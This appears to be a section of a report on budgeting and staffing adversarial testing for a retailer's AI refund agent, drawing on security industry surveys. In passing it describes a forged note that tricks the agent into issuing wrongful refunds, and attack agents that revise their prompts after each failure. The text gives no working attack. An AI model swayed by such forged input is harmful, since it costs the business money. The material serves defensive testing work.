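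None of these surveys shows how much money goes to adversarial testing. They also leave out some of that spending, because their questions were about security budgets. If the retailer's product team runs tests through the same model account that serves customers, the cost appears on the product's bill.

Security teams often pay for work they share with other teams. In Pentera's survey, 56% of respondents said several teams shared ownership of AI security, while 20% said the security team owned it alone. ISG (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that security teams most often own AI jointly with data, IT or engineering teams. A security team might therefore pay for a testing tool while nobody sets aside time for product engineers to deal with its findings.

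It is less clear whether companies have enough money. In ISG's survey, 58% of respondents called their security budgets too small for AI risks, but only 17% of Pentera's respondents named budget as a barrier. Pentera asked only for the two biggest barriers, so a company short of money could still have named expertise and visibility instead.

At least 12% of companies in Pentera's survey must be moving money to AI from other security work. All but one of the 300 respondents said AI was increasing their security spending or headcount for 2026, yet 34% expected total security spending to stay flat or fall. Pentera excluded salaries from total spending, so some of that 34% may only be adding staff. The share expecting to add staff alone is 21% in Pentera's text but 14% in its chart, and the 12% estimate uses the higher figure.

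Insurers can also prompt spending. In Pentera's survey, 44% of respondents said their cyber insurer required proof of penetration testing on their AI systems. A caption misstates this as 44% of insurers. Such a requirement helps a CISO get money for an annual test, but not for retesting after each change.

Pentera's respondents also reported more testing than the Kiteworks and IBM surveys found, with 68% saying their offensive security work covered prompt injection or similar attacks. Only 52% said they assigned penetration testers to AI systems, so some of the 68% may have been describing other exercises or plans.

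### Team sizes and missing skills

*The 2026 State of AI-Era AppSec* (O'Neal, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of more than 250 people involved in application security, which protects the software a company builds. Asked how they secured AI applications, 41% chose dedicated testing tools, 27% a comprehensive programme with its own resources, and 14% a red-team approach, while 18% had no specific strategy. The sponsor, StackHawk, sells application testing, which is close to the most popular answer. The percentages add up to 100, so respondents probably gave one answer each, and the 14% may leave out companies that have a red team inside a larger programme.

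People have to read the findings that tools produce, and half of O'Neal's respondents said their teams spent at least 40% of their time deciding which findings were real and important. StackHawk's heading, "Triage consumes half of AppSec's time", is wrong because the half refers to respondents, not time. Even so, a team of four that spends 40% of its time on triage has the equivalent of only 2.4 full-time staff left for everything else.

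Most of O'Neal's respondents worked with medium or large development organisations, and 84% had application security teams of at least four people. Smaller companies can't expect that many. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) compares software security programmes at 130 companies. Together they had about 3,600 security specialists for 270,000 developers, or 1.3 specialists per 100 developers. At that ratio, a team of four would serve 300 developers, and a retailer with 60 developers would have less than one full-time specialist. Black Duck sells software security products, but its figures come from assessing the companies, which makes them more useful than a quick poll.

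A retailer setting a security budget can use the benchmark from RH-ISAC, an industry body for retail and hospitality companies. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*, security spending averaged 0.75% of revenue in 2025, or $3 million for a retailer with sales of $400 million. The article also puts IT at 3.9% of revenue and security at 5.8% of the IT budget, which would give the same retailer only about $900,000. Averages taken across different companies may not be consistent with each other, so neither figure is a safe target.

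Expertise seems scarcer than staff in general. Half of Pentera's respondents named a lack of internal expertise among their two biggest barriers, and 30% named unclear testing methods. In a 2026 SANS Institute workforce survey of almost 1,000 people, 60% said that not having the right staff was a bigger problem than not having enough. The Linux Foundation (2026) found gaps in AI security skills at 57% of organisations. SANS and the Linux Foundation both sell training, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The surveys also treat AI security as one skill, although testing the refund agent requires someone who can write a convincing forged note and someone who can work out how many test runs are needed for a reliable result.

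People with the whole set of skills are expensive. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles*, citing SANS, gives a salary of up to $220,000 for an AI red team specialist, which doesn't include the employer's other costs.

### Four ways to staff the work

| Pattern | Company it suits | Main cost | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI red team | One that builds many AI products or its own models | Specialist salaries | Most releases never reach the team |
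| Existing security testers, retrained | One that already has an application security team | Training, and the work that testers put aside | Their old duties leave no time for AI |
| Security champions | One with several product or ML teams | Part of each champion's working week | Managers give the title but not the time |
| Outside firms or bug bounties | One without testers, or any company before a major launch | A fee per test or per valid finding | Nobody repeats the attacks after the next change |

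A dedicated team of three at the top salary would cost $660,000 a year. The largest companies in Pentera's data, those with at least 10,000 employees, spent an average of $354,000 a year on penetration testing, which probably excludes salaries. A company therefore needs many AI products to justify such a team, and even Microsoft's team runs only about four operations per 100 releases. In 2020, only six of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed were ready to assign anyone to AI security. A cheap team may achieve little, like the four part-time interns Ren and colleagues encountered.

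Retraining is more common than hiring. The Linux Foundation found that 57% of organisations responded to skill gaps by training existing staff, while 49% hired. Respondents preferred training mainly because existing staff know the business, but also because they thought it cost less. Black Duck reports that leading companies in its 2026 comparison handled AI within their existing software security programmes and moved training from the classroom into daily work. At the retailer, the product security engineer could learn by working with the product team to turn one real attack into a regression test. This plan fails if the engineer still has to triage every finding from the website scanner, so a manager has to take away some of that work.

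In the BSIMM14 comparison, 87.7% of companies hired outside testers for penetration tests. The testers' main advantage is that they haven't seen the engineers' tests and don't share the engineers' assumptions. But they don't know the retailer's refund policy and usually leave after delivering a report. The retailer should ask for the exact text of each attack, the number of attempts and the number of successes, so that the test owner can store and repeat the attacks.

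A bug bounty pays outsiders who report valid flaws and can continue after launch. Checking reports about an AI agent takes longer than usual, because a real attack may still fail when staff try it. If the forged note produces a refund 2% of the time, someone who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of getting no refund and might reject a correct report.

Microsoft also gets outside help from an alliance with 18 university labs, which it funds through unrestricted gifts that aren't tied to its products or to agreed results. Some labs study how attackers can manipulate AI systems, while others study how AI can help defenders. The gifts pay for research rather than product testing. A retailer could more easily copy Microsoft's separate network of outside specialists, for instance by paying a few Portuguese speakers to attack the agent before it starts answering tickets from Brazil.

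### Whether security champions help

A security champion costs less than a specialist only if the champion's other work can wait. SBA Research, which sells a champion programme, suggests that developers spend about half their working time on training and then on the role. The companies in BSIMM14 had 7,500 champions, or 2.8 per 100 developers. At that ratio, a retailer with 60 developers would have about two champions, who would together spend the equivalent of one full-time post on the role.

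The case for champions rests mostly on a correlation. Synopsys reports that companies with champions scored 25% higher on average in BSIMM14 and calls this a measurable impact, but Black Duck says in its report that the data can't show which is the cause and which the effect. Older programmes tend to have higher scores and are also more likely to have champions. Among companies assessed more than once, 78% had champions, compared with 52% of those on their first assessment. The score also counts security activities rather than attacks prevented, so a company could raise its score without becoming harder to defraud.

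The report gives inconsistent figures for how common champions are. In the main text, more than 80% of the highest-scoring companies had them, compared with 20% of the lowest-scoring, but a highlighted passage on the next page gives 88% and 38%. Champions are more common at high-scoring companies in both sets of figures, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed the appointment of security champions in five development teams at a large e-commerce company and held 15 interviews. Adoption of secure practices varied widely between teams, as did the champions' knowledge and commitment. The champions agreed, however, that security experts and management gave them too little support. The study is good evidence that appointing champions isn't enough, but with five teams at one company, it can't show how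 well champions work in general.

Forrester's *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* lists similar problems: companies underestimate the work of running a programme, and champions with vague, growing duties lose interest. It advises starting with a narrow role and agreeing on how much time champions will spend on it. At the retailer, one product engineer could spend half a day a week keeping the refund tests current and telling the security team whenever the agent gets a new tool.

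A company should also check that its champions are active. UKHSA's *Security champions* (2025), a standard from the UK Health Security Agency, rates a team green only if its champion has training and takes part, and amber if the team has merely named someone.

### An assumed budget for the refund agent

Every figure in this budget is an assumption. The retailer has 200 tests, runs each one 50 times and pays $0.02 per run. Its staff make 20 changes a day to the agent, an engineer costs $75 an hour, and each failed test takes 30 minutes to triage.

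| Item | Calculation | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Full suite, every night | 200 tests × 50 runs × $0.02 | $200 |
| Full suite, on every change | $200 × 20 changes | $4,000 |
| Small suite, on every change | 20 tests × 10 runs × $0.02 × 20 changes | $80 |
| Nightly full suite plus small suite on changes | $200 + $80 | $280 |
| Triage | 5 failures × 30 minutes × $75 an hour | $188 |

The agent saves the retailer about $830 a day by handling 400 refunds that staff would otherwise process by hand. The retailer can't justify running every test on every change, which would cost nearly five times that saving. The nightly plan costs $468 a day with triage, still more than half of the saving. The agent answers other tickets too, so its full value is higher, but the retailer might reasonably look for cuts. If it ran the 40 tests for its most expensive risks every night and the full suite once a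 week, the average daily cost of running tests would fall from $200 to about $69. But it could then take up to a week to notice that a silent model update had broken something covered only by the other 160 tests.

A run with a short ticket and a check of the refund log might cost $0.02. Using a second model to play the customer or judge the reply adds more calls, and at $0.10 a run the $280 plan would cost $1,400.

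Triage takes 2.5 hours a day, or about 0.3 of a full-time post, but this estimate depends on how often tests fail by chance. The small suite produces 400 test results a day. If the agent is safe in 90% of runs on every test and the pass mark is 80%, about 28 tests a day will fail by chance. Reading those would take 14 hours a day, or nearly two full-time posts.

Triaging one failure costs $37.50, as much as 1,875 runs, so the retailer should use model runs to save people's time. Rerunning each of the 28 failed tests 50 times before calling an engineer would cost $28 and usually leave no failures to triage.

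In RAMPART's released code, a single unsafe run fails the test, so reruns don't help. Under this rule, an agent that is safe 98% of the time would fail about 73 of the 400 tests a day, and triage would need more than four full-time staff. The engineer who sets the pass mark therefore also decides how many people the company needs for triage.

### Who should pay for runs and for triage

The product team should pay for the nightly runs and the runs on each change, because it benefits from the agent and decides how often to change it. If prompt edits double to 40 a day, the team's bill rises by $80, which gives the product manager a reason to combine small edits, but also to cut the number of runs. Someone outside the team should therefore approve any reduction in runs, as with deleting a test.

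The ML team should pay for comparisons when it wants to switch models. A full comparison costs $2,480 for 310 runs of each of the 200 tests on both versions. That is small next to the refunds the company would pay if it discovered the difference only after switching.

Triage belongs in the security budget, because a product manager who paid for it could save money by leaving failures unread. But if security paid for unlimited triage, the product team could send security careless changes at no cost. At the retailer, security could fund 0.3 of a post and charge the product team for any time beyond that. Repairs would stay in the product budget.

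In a small company, all of this may come from one budget, and the division matters less. A manager still has to free up 2.5 hours a day by taking other work off someone's list, whereas the supplier bills for model usage whether or not anyone planned for it.

### How AI agents change the costs

AI is making attacks cheaper to write, but the size of the saving is unknown. Neither the SANS Institute's figures on AI in red-team work nor Siva Kumar's account of faster testing at Microsoft includes a cost per test or per flaw found.

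Cheaper attacks can still raise total costs. If an AI agent wrote another 200 tests for the retailer overnight, the nightly runs would cost $400 instead of $200. At the same failure rate, triage would take about 0.6 of a full-time post instead of 0.3. Someone would also have to check that the new tests define a wrongful refund correctly, because a test with the wrong refund rule produces failures that nobody can fix.

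Agents that revise their attacks after each failure cost more to run than stored tests. An agent that makes ten attempts at each test uses ten times as many runs, plus its own model calls. Such agents are worth paying for because revision sharply raised success rates in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The retailer could run one every week or before a model change, then store the attacks that worked and repeat them cheaply every night.

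AI could also do part of the triage. An agent could check the refund log, rerun the attack on the old model and group failures that seem to have the same cause. That would help many teams, since 71% of O'Neal's respondents called alert fatigue (weariness from too many warnings) a moderate to critical challenge. The product manager would still have to settle doubtful cases under the refund policy.

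The saving may raise hiring costs later. SANS warns in its workforce survey that AI is automating the entry-level work through which security staff have traditionally learned the job. If the retailer's junior engineers never read failed tests, the retailer may have to pay the specialist's price for its next product security engineer.
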